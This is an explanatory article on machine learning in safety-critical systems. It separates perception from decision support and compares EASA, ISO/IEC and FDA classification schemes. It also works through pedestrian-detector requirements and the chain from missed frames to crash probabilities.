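# Machine learning for perception and for decision support in safety-critical systems: the two functions and their risks

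## Safety-critical systems and the two things machine learning does in them

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can cause physical harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include cars, passenger jets, nuclear reactors, train brakes, ventilators and radiation therapy machines. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rules that the software in these systems followed. In machine learning (ML), an algorithm instead adjusts a program until its outputs fit a large body of example data. ML components now work in driver assistance, medical imaging, drones and mobile robots, where they mostly do one of two jobs, perception or decision support.

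One job is perception, which means working out what is the case, such as whether a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead or a scan shows a tumour. The other is deciding what to do about it. A component with this job uses a description of the situation to issue an alert, recommend a dose or apply the brakes. Engineers call this decision support if a person still makes the decision, and automated decision if nobody reviews the output. Perception and decision fail in different ways and need different safeguards, so safety work on an ML component starts with distinguishing them.

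### Hazard, risk, requirement, domain

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in the conditions of use. For a car that brakes by itself when someone steps into the road, the hazard is that the car is closing on a person at speed without braking. Nobody has been harmed yet, and the person may still jump clear.

Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, adapts this definition from an international guide for writers of standards. No system is free of risk, so the committee considers a system safe if its risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level depends on context and differs, for example, between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. It can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million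 flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

For each hazard, engineers write safety requirements that specify what the system must do, and how reliably, to keep the risk tolerable. For the braking car, one requirement might be that it can brake from 50 km/h and stop before reaching any person standing in the lane, in all but a stated fraction of encounters.

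Requirements hold only within an operational domain, the set of stated conditions in which the designers mean the system to be safe, such as dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The National Academies committee defines the term slightly differently in the summary of its report, as "the domain covered by training data". But elsewhere in the report it warns of training data that fail to cover the domain, which makes sense only if the two can differ. They can differ when, for example, a manufacturer declares wet roads part of the domain but has hardly any pictures of them.

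### Why a training set stands in for a specification

The rule for when the car should brake needs no machine learning. If the car travels at speed *v*, the system takes *t* seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car at a rate *a*, the car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, this distance is about 21 metres. An engineer can write a rule that the car must brake before a person is closer than that, and a colleague can check it.

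A camera produces a grid of numbers, and nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies which grids show a pedestrian, who might be a child half hidden by a parked van, a man under an umbrella, or someone pushing a bicycle at dusk. The National Academies committee likewise sees no clear way to specify that an image contains a car.

Before deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), engineers designed by hand the visual features that a program should look for. According to the National Academies committee, the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 26 percent with the older methods to under 3 percent with deep networks. This improvement is the main reason safety-critical systems use machine learning.

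To train a pedestrian detector, people first draw a box around each object in a large set of street images and attach a label such as "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far the network's outputs differ from the labels. The labelled images take the place of a written definition of a pedestrian, so, as the National Academies committee puts it, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples.

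Training data is always an incomplete specification, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and other sensor readings. Developers therefore have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, doubt that safety can rest on this assumption, because failures of safety-critical systems often come from unforeseen cases that do not behave like the cases near them.

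A training set can also specify the wrong thing. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Annotation mistakes also become part of the specification. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a person, the training set labels that person's location as empty. A reviewer can read a written requirement and notice a missing clause, but nobody can check a few million photographs, or the network trained on them, in that way.

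Developers also use ML for decisions, but for different reasons. Often someone could write a rule, as with the braking distance, but a learned one performs better or adapts more easily. In other cases the goal is hard to write down. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, where a human driver fills in many details that the instruction leaves out, and an autonomous system has to fill them in itself.

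### Sense, understand, decide, act

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The system senses its surroundings by measuring properties, such as air pressure with a barometer. To understand them, it computes more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude, which requires correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and computed properties together form the world model, the system's internal record of its surroundings. The system uses this model to decide on a course of action, then acts. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors detect the change, and the loop begins again.

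The same steps fit a hospital ward that uses software to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Step | Car with automatic braking | Ward with a sepsis warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Camera and radar return pixels and echoes | Bedside monitors and the laboratory return pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood results |
| Understand | Pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, walking left to right | This patient probably has early sepsis |
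| Decide | Brake, or hold speed | Alert the nurse; recommend antibiotics and fluids |
| Act | The brakes close | A doctor or nurse treats the patient |

The car can run the whole loop without a person. On the ward, a person carries out the last step and, as long as the software only advises, makes the final decision in the third step. The software's recommendation is still the output of a decision function, but a person can reject it before it affects the patient.

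Any of the middle steps may be conventional software, ML or a mixture. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, point out that when a system chooses for itself, the safety of its decisions becomes a technical problem, and engineers have to analyse those decisions as they would any other part of the design. With older software, either a person decided or the program followed rules that a person had fixed at design time, so the safety of decisions depended largely on training, procedures and supervision.

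### One division in three vocabularies

Several groups divide the loop into two halves but name them differently. Jha and colleagues call them perception and action. Perception builds and maintains a model of the world, and action uses that model to plan and execute. To make the safety case, engineers must show that the model stays accurate as the world changes and that the actions are safe given the model. Jha and colleagues also hold that actions are easier to guard with conventional software. The York group calls the halves understanding and deciding, and groups sensing with understanding and acting with deciding.

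The National Academies committee sorts ML capabilities under "Perception and Language" and "Decision Making and Control", and adds a third heading, "Interaction and Collaboration", for systems that adapt to users or work with other systems. It probably added the third heading because it is surveying what ML can do, whereas the other two groups want to divide up a safety argument. An assistive feeding robot that adapts to its user fits the third heading, but it still has to perceive the food and choose a movement.

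A car needs to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the sources disagree about how to classify such forecasts. The National Academies committee puts them under decision making and control. Jha and colleagues put them in the world model, which for them includes each road user's likely path and even inferred intent. The second classification suits a safety analysis better because "she will wait at the kerb" is a claim about the world, and events can prove it false whatever the car then does.

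### A wrong picture and a wrong decision

Under the York group's test for separating the risks, a perception error makes the system's picture of the situation wrong, while a decision error is a choice that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

Perception errors come in two basic forms. A miss, or false negative, leaves out something that is there, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes or a tumour on a scan. A false alarm, or false positive, reports something that is not there. Jha and colleagues imagine a camera system that correctly labels a van from a distance but reports a bicycle closer up, because someone has painted one on the van's rear doors. Osborne and colleagues reverse the usual meaning of "false negative", using it for something the system has on record that does not exist. An output can also give the right object the wrong position or speed.

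In the stopping-distance example, a decision error can occur even when every entry in the world model is right, including the pedestrian's exact position and the packed snow on the road. If the braking rule still assumes a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared when the tyres can manage only 2, the car will start to brake at 21 metres when it needs about 55. On the ward, the software may identify sepsis correctly but recommend a volume of fluid that is dangerous for a patient whose heart failure is in the record.

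No world model contains everything, so "perfect" has to be defined carefully. Jha and colleagues offer a workable standard, which they call "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model must also be safe in the world. The reverse need not hold, so the model may be overcautious and include, for example, a possible vehicle behind a truck that blocks the view. False alarms can still cause harm. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle that stops at a roundabout when no cyclist is coming, and may brake so abruptly that the vehicle behind runs into it.

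A perception system can work correctly even when it is uncertain, as when a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead and its output reflects that uncertainty. In that case, the National Academies committee would have the car slow down and approach until the cameras can resolve the object. Keeping the same speed would be a decision error.

The York group gives each half its own safety analysis. In the analysis of understanding, the group looks for ways errors could enter the world model and lead to hazardous decisions. It adapts the hazard and operability study, an established technique in which a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from its intent. This analysis covers both the limits of sensors (in rain or glare, for example) and the characteristic mistakes of ML models. In the analysis of deciding, the group looks for choices that are undesirable in themselves.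 Each analysis produces its own safety requirements, which feed into the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The approach remains in use in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which lists the analysis of a system's decisions as a separate activity.

In practice the two analyses overlap. In the procedure that Osborne and colleagues propose for decisions, analysts list the features of the surroundings that bear on a choice, such as a cyclist on the roundabout, and the options, such as entering or waiting. They then combine each option with the actual state of the surroundings and the state the system has recorded, and mark the combinations that could lead to harm. In some of these combinations the recorded state is wrong, so the procedure finds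 perception errors as well as decision errors. An analyst who wants to know which function to fix still has to apply the test to each hazardous case.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained a component and the data it receives in use, can cause errors in both perception and decision support. The National Academies committee names three sources of it. The training data may include few examples from part of the operational domain, as when a network that learned stop signs in ordinary conditions encounters them in much harsher ones. Developers may have trained on simulations, often because real examples of a dangerous situation are hard to collect. The mix of cases may also change, as when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to a veterans' hospital where previously rare cases are common. This can cause errors because learning algorithms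 tend to gain accuracy on common cases by making mistakes on rare ones. A change of equipment alone can cause a shift, and the committee reports that ML models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner have lost accuracy on images from another.

Like perception, learned decision-making can fail when conditions change. In one experiment that the committee describes, researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to control a racing drone. The drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily after a small change to the track. An operational domain defined only as "indoor drone racing" would have covered both tracks.

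## Working out which function a component serves and how much safety depends on it

The name of an ML component is a poor guide to its function. An "alert" may state a fact or tell someone what to do, and an "assistant" may leave its user no time to disagree. An engineer or assessor can sort components more reliably by asking four questions about the output:

1. Does it state a fact or propose an action?
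2. Does a machine or a person use it?
3. How much time is there to check it?
4. What else would prevent the harm if it were wrong?

What a component outputs and who or what uses that output show which function it serves. The other protections in place and the time available to check the output show how much safety depends on the component.

### Answering the questions

An output is a factual claim if events can prove it right or wrong whatever anyone does next. "Pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" is a factual claim. "Brake" is not, because a command can be unwise but not false. A 30 percent chance that a scan shows cancer is also a factual claim, though an uncertain one. If the hospital has the program flag every scan above 20 percent, the flag is a decision, because someone chose that threshold by weighing missed cancers against needless recalls. When a single network turns camera images directly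 into steering commands, its output contains no factual claim to check.

If a machine uses the output, an error passes into the next step unless another mechanism stops it. A person using the output may catch the error, but may also follow it because of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of one, against other evidence). Some outputs go to both a machine and a person, as when a detector triggers the brakes and a dashboard warning light. The analyst then needs to assess each use separately.

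The time available to check an output runs from when it appears to the last moment a correction would still prevent the harm. The car in the earlier example needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If its detector first reports a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 9 metres, which it covers in about two thirds of a second, too little time for any driver to review the detection.

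Other protections may lie outside the software. McDermid and colleagues mention the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains run without human control. Physical barriers restrict access to the track and a signalling system controls the traffic, so safety would depend less on a component that looked for people on that track than on the same component in a car. McDermid and colleagues also note that a care robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory and still present different hazards. A component's function and its importance to safety therefore need to be assessed again at each new site.

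A protection counts only if it still works when the component is wrong. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate radar misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. A backup that uses the same camera as the detector adds almost nothing when fog blocks the camera's view. The National Academies committee sees a similar weakness in components that check whether a car is still inside its operational domain. If such a component relies on ML to recognise fog, it will make errors too.

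### Four components sorted

| Component | What the output says | Who uses it | Time to check | Other protection | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car that brakes by itself | Fact: "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" | Braking software | Under a second | Separate radar, if fitted; the driver; the pedestrian's own reaction | Perception |
| Sepsis alert on a ward | Fact and action: "probable sepsis, see this patient now" | Nurse or doctor | Minutes, shared with other patients | Routine observations; staff's own suspicion | Decision support resting on perception |
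| Mammogram reader | Fact: "suspicious area here" | Radiologist | Minutes, with no emergency | Second radiologist, in some programmes; biopsy | Perception by content, decision support by use |
| Collision-avoidance adviser in a cockpit | Action: "climb" | Pilot | Seconds | Air traffic control; the view from the window | Decision support in form, close to automated decision in practice |

The mammogram reader is hard to classify because it serves both functions. Its output is a claim about the breast that a biopsy or a later scan can confirm or refute, so it carries the risks of perception. It also carries the risks of advice, because the radiologist uses the output to decide whether to call the woman back. A radiologist may dismiss a correct mark after many false ones, or look less carefully at a scan that the software has left unmarked. The analyst needs separate evidence about each set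 of risks. Testing the software alone on stored scans measures its misses and false alarms, but not how radiologists respond to its marks.

The protections also differ with the type of error. After a false alarm, a biopsy can catch the mistake before any surgery. After a miss, there may be no further check until the next screening round, unless a radiologist sees the tumour anyway. An analyst should therefore ask what else would prevent the harm separately for misses and for false alarms.

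A component's function can change without any change to its software. If a screening programme lets the software clear scans it rates as normal without a radiologist looking at them, the software makes an automated decision about every woman it clears.

Time matters most for the collision-avoidance adviser. Two airliners flying towards each other at 250 metres per second each close at 500 metres per second, so from 10 kilometres apart they would meet in 20 seconds. In that time the pilot has to hear the advice, judge it and move the aircraft out of the way. In cloud, the pilot cannot judge the advice by looking out of the window.

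### EASA's levels: who has authority

Regulators and standards bodies grade reliance on ML in their own ways, and each method covers only some of the four questions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades systems by what they do and how much authority the human user keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets out six levels.

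| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
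| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

The difference between 1A and 1B is roughly the difference between stating a fact and proposing an action. EASA puts predictions in 1A, along with other additions to the information the user sees. A system is 1B if it helps the user choose among possible actions, even if the only choice is to accept or amend one suggestion. The collision-avoidance adviser is therefore a 1B system. If it flew the climb itself while the pilot could check and override every move, it would be 2A. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and can renegotiate them in flight. For 3A, it describes an operator who monitors a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

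Issue 02 is less clear about a system that carries out an action the user has chosen. One note allows automatic action at Level 1, but the description of Level 2A includes an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided. In such cases, EASA's general rule is that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

EASA also tells applicants to classify the whole ML-based system by the task it shares with the user, rather than split it into small functions. If several levels apply, the system gets the highest one, and keeps it even when running in a mode that would merit a lower level. A detector inside an automatic braking system would therefore not count as mere information support, because the braking system acts. This approach classifies the system soundly but does not replace the separate analyses of perception and decision.

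The levels leave largely implicit how much time the user has to check an output. At Level 2 the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action, but the definitions set no minimum time for this. They also omit other safeguards that would prevent the harm. EASA covers those through the safety assessment and a separate grade for criticality, the assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Issue 02 initially excludes ML trained by supervised learning (on labelled examples) from airborne items at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. An advisory system at Level 1B, which leaves the pilot full authority, can therefore still be too critical for EASA to accept.

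EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August, which would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for automated information work with no direct user and no link to decisions. Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal is due in 2026 to add them to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

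### ISO/IEC usage levels: how close the ML is to the safety function

Engineers of industrial machinery start from the safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there, such as a light curtain stopping a press when a hand enters. Mariani (2023) noted in the slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that engineers had little guidance on using AI for such functions. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024 to help provide that guidance.

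The report grades AI by usage level and technology class. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, in which KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes the draft, explains that usage levels differ by how far the AI could influence the safety function and that the risk assessment combines the two grades.

At usage level A, the AI works inside the safety-related system. The level is A1 if the AI can make decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, as when it only diagnoses faults. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing the system, with the same split into B1 and B2. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two well enough.

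The technology classes depend on how well engineers can verify the AI. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for achieving them. In Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. The worst combination is A1 with Class III, where the AI can make automatic decisions inside the safety system and engineers have no accepted way to show that it is good enough.

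A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is at usage level A1. If the detector only slowed the car early for comfort, while a conventional radar system handled emergency braking, it might move to level C, or to D if its failures could not disturb the radar system. The usage levels therefore partly reflect what else would prevent the harm, and they reflect whether a machine acts on the output. They do not distinguish outputs that state facts from those that propose actions, or account for how much time a person has to check. They suit machinery better than clinics, where the last safeguard is often a doctor. The technology class adds information about how well a component can be verified, which can differ greatly between two components with identical answers to the four questions.

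A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a technical specification. Its first part, on requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. For the second part, on guidance, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* includes in its scope both AI inside a safety-related function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI-based system safe.

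### The FDA's criteria: whether a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. A device comes under FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. Congress set the test in a law of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. Software escapes the device category only if it meets all four of these criteria:

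- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

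The criterion about images and signals covers much of medical perception, but it applies based on the software's input rather than its output. If software drafts a summary and a guideline-based diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, FDA would not treat it as a device, provided it meets the other conditions. If the software produces the findings itself by analysing the image, it is a device. Software that highlights abnormalities in an image and grades their severity is also a device, and this includes typical mammogram-reading software.

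A sepsis alert is a device for different reasons. FDA regards an alarm for a life-threatening condition as a specific diagnostic output or directive that supports a time-critical decision. If the software also uses a stream of repeated measurements, the rule on patterns makes it a device too. FDA's example is software that uses hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating.

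FDA considers time pressure under the criterion on independent review, because it thinks a professional with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, FDA's revision of 6 January 2026 dropped most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the criterion on recommendations, but kept it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. On 29 January FDA issued a correction that removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

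A doctor can have plenty of time to review software's advice and still have too little information to check it. FDA describes software that analyses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The task is not urgent, but FDA still calls the software a device. The developers do not adequately disclose its inputs, give details of how independent the development and test data were, or identify the variables that most influenced a recommendation.

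The January revision also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that FDA will not enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that proposes a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation gives the doctor no alternatives to compare, so the basis for it has to be especially clear.

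Of the three schemes, FDA's deals most directly with the time available to check the output. It also depends on who uses the output, since software that advises patients or carers does not qualify for the exemption. Other safeguards, such as a second radiologist or a later biopsy, do not affect whether the software is a device, although either could make an error much less dangerous.

### When advice leaves no room to disagree

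The most common mistake in classifying a component is to call it advice because a person receives the output, without asking whether that person could reject it. With the collision-avoidance adviser, for example, the pilot formally has full authority but only seconds to use it. Under airline procedures for existing collision-avoidance systems, pilots must also follow the instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That is sensible, since hesitation could be fatal, but it means the pilot is mostly carrying out the system's decision.

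FDA's examples show that urgency can determine whether it intends to oversee otherwise identical software. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside FDA's enforcement. If the same software forecasts that risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee. Similarly, software that recommends a course of care for back pain can stay outside enforcement if the pain is chronic, but FDA intends to oversee it if the pain is acute and follows an injury.

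Advice can also come too often for people to check it. Suppose a nurse receives 150 alerts in a 12-hour shift and needs four minutes to check each one properly. There is time to check any single alert, but checking them all would take ten hours and leave too little time to look after patients. None of the three schemes bases its grade on the number of outputs each person receives, so an analyst has to count them separately. The count should come from the busiest shift, because an average can hide the hours in which checking stops.

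A component's classification can become wrong when the system around it changes. A manufacturer may first use a pedestrian detector for a dashboard warning and later connect it to the brakes. A hospital may first require a doctor to approve every recommended dose and later let the pump start unless someone objects. In both cases the ML component is the same, but who or what uses its output, or how much time there is to check it, has changed, and safety now depends on it more.

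EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For approved aviation organisations, it says an ML tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such checks. An assessor can apply the same distinction elsewhere by timing reviewers on real cases at real workloads. If reviewers cannot finish the check before they have to act, the component is making automated decisions, and the safety argument should not rely on their review.

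## How perception errors become hazards, and how to set the requirement

When a pedestrian detector triggers the brakes, the car brakes before a driver can check the detector's output. Engineers therefore need to know which errors the detector can make, which of them could hurt someone, and how rare each has to be. The National Academies committee concludes that perception systems built with ML will never be perfect, and that the rest of the design has to allow for their mistakes.

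### From error to hazard

A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, assign the wrong class, give the wrong position or speed, or produce its output too late. In a car that acts on the output, each kind of error leads to a hazard in a different way.

| Error | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The detector reports nothing where a woman is crossing | The car closes on her without braking |
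| False detection | The detector reports a traffic cone as a pedestrian | The car brakes hard in front of the vehicle behind |
| Wrong class | The detector labels a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle | The system expects her to move along the lane, and does not brake as she crosses it |
| Wrong position or speed | The detector places an oncoming car too far away | The car turns across its path |
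| Late output | The detection arrives 0.3 seconds late | At 50 km/h the car travels 4 metres further before braking |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how a team rated the two main hazards of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads that the team built in a simulator. SMIRK's radar finds objects on a collision course, and an ML component checks the camera image to see whether the object is a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated false braking, or "ghost braking", as slightly less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost impossible to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The rating for misses depends on an attentive driver. If nobody were watching the road, a miss would be as hard to control as ghost braking.

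How dangerous a perception error is depends on the situation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that missing a nearby vehicle may cause a crash, while missing a distant one may not matter. A single bad frame (one image or one sensor sweep) is also usually harmless, because later software combines many frames. They therefore define hazards as patterns of errors in particular situations, such as repeatedly failing to detect an oncoming car while waiting to turn left. General accuracy scores count every error alike, so a detector can improve its score without becoming safer.

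### Why detectors make these errors

Some errors start with the sensor. Distance, darkness and rain make an image ambiguous, and a camera cannot show what is behind a parked van. The other errors come from what the network learned.

Gaps in the training data are the simplest of these. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, gives the example of a detection algorithm that ignores a skateboarder because the people in its training data all moved at walking speed. Even when the data include a rare case, training may produce a network that misses it. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a network that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of its average detection rate, and it can recover that loss by detecting slightly more of the other pedestrians.

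Spurious cues, like the snow that was treated as evidence for a bear, can also mislead a pedestrian detector. If most of the people in its training images are on marked crossings, the network may learn to rely on the stripes and fail to detect someone who crosses elsewhere. Testers can look for such cues by changing the background of an image and checking whether the output changes.

Labelling errors damage testing as well as training. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, consider a labelled box that leaves out a pedestrian's arm or leg. A test that measures position against that box could pass a detector whose position error is too large. If the labelled boxes are too big, the network learns to treat free road as occupied.

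Distribution shift can develop after a car leaves the factory, for example as its camera lens gets scratched. Even within the operational domain, some inputs will be new to the network, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. According to the National Academies committee, a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a new object differs from familiar ones in other features, the network may represent it as something familiar, and novelty detectors may miss it too.

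### Small changes that flip the output

A detector can also fail on an image almost identical to one it handles correctly. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The change may be invisible to a person, and some attacks work on real streets, using small stickers on a traffic sign. Defences have had limited success. Jha and colleagues cite work in which researchers easily bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs.

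RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures "robust accuracy", the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. In 2025 the National Academies committee reported that researchers had made progress on the benchmark but had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 percent. Mathematical methods can prove that a network resists some attacks, but the committee found that the methods cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

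Robust accuracy measures the worst case, in which an attacker has searched for a damaging change to the image. Rain or dirt will seldom produce exactly that change, so a robust accuracy of 70 percent does not mean that a car would misread 30 percent of what it passes. Jha and colleagues still think adversarial examples matter when there is no attacker, because they show that an image the network classifies correctly may differ by only a few pixels from several that it classifies wrongly. This is good evidence against assuming that a detector will handle a new image correctly because it handled a similar one. It does not show how often ordinary driving produces such an image, so engineers still have to measure the failure rate with tests in realistic conditions.

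### From a rule for the car to a rule for the detector

Gauerhof and colleagues show how to derive requirements on a vehicle's detector from a safety requirement on the vehicle. They consider a self-driving car in a British town, in daylight and varying weather. For simplicity, they assume that pedestrians cross only at crossings. The car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, a requirement that would apply whether or not the car used ML.

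They then work out what the detector has to deliver for the car to meet that requirement:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on it or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each of them within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It must do all this throughout the operational domain, and despite specified faults elsewhere in the system.

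The limit of one frame in five is based on the rest of the system, because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50 centimetres is a judgement about how much safety margin is enough.

Gauerhof and colleagues say that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming that it loses about 20 km/h per second when braking comfortably on a damp road. At that rate, the car would stop in 3 seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow 1.5 seconds for detection and reaction, but they do not give that reason. The car in the study by Salay and colleagues brakes comfortably at only about 2 metres per second squared, and would need 69 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Because the required detection distance depends on the braking rate, an assessor should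 ask for both.

Because the detector learns from examples, Gauerhof and colleagues use these requirements to derive 14 more for the data. The images must show the types of crossing found on British roads, pedestrians at every distance the decision software needs, and the effects of known faults such as lens wear. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension.

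Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset called JAAD against this list. Its developers recorded it during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British crossings, no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, although the requirement concerns people 50 metres away. They concluded that the dataset was not sufficient.

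A detector trained on this data also performed worst where the requirement was most demanding. Gauerhof and colleagues measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over settings that allow different numbers of false detections. The rate was 29 percent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It was 8 percent for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall but 47 percent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are generally farther away. They could not test the limit of one missed frame in five because they had no system that followed each pedestrian from frame to frame. The example therefore shows how to find a detector's shortcomings, but not that any detector can meet the requirements.

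SMIRK's developers adapted these requirements and added more numerical targets. Their detector may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 percent of five-frame sequences, it may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. They took their accuracy target of 93 percent from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) have since presented the AMLAS process in a journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Reusing a target from an earlier example makes studies easier to compare, but it does not show how many people a car that meets the target would hit.

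### Linking missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues try to supply that link. They noticed that safety arguments for self-driving cars contained claims about crashes per million miles and claims about the share of images a detector gets right, with nothing to connect them. Their method starts with the situations in which an error could cause a crash and splits the crash probability for each situation into three factors:

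P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The detector mainly affects the middle factor. Engineers estimate that factor separately for conditions that make perception harder, such as crowds or rain, and work back from the pattern to error rates in single frames.

In the case study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector processes ten frames a second from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A tracker, the software that follows each object over time, drops the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues calculated that a crash becomes unavoidable only if the car then stops braking for at least 0.48 seconds, or five more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during an approach that lasts at most 55 frames.

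In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 frames of crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limits on these rates are 6.7 percent and 11 percent. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is then at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones.

Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, the ceiling on the probability of a crash in any tenth of a second is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation assumes that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, so this ceiling allows one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one in every 5,000 kilometres of driving, which no regulator would accept. The true rate could be far lower, since almost nine tenths of the ceiling comes from crowded scenes, for which there were only 67 test frames. If more tests brought the limit for crowded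 scenes down to the limit for ordinary scenes, the ceiling would fall to about one crash in 43,000 kilometres without any change to the detector.

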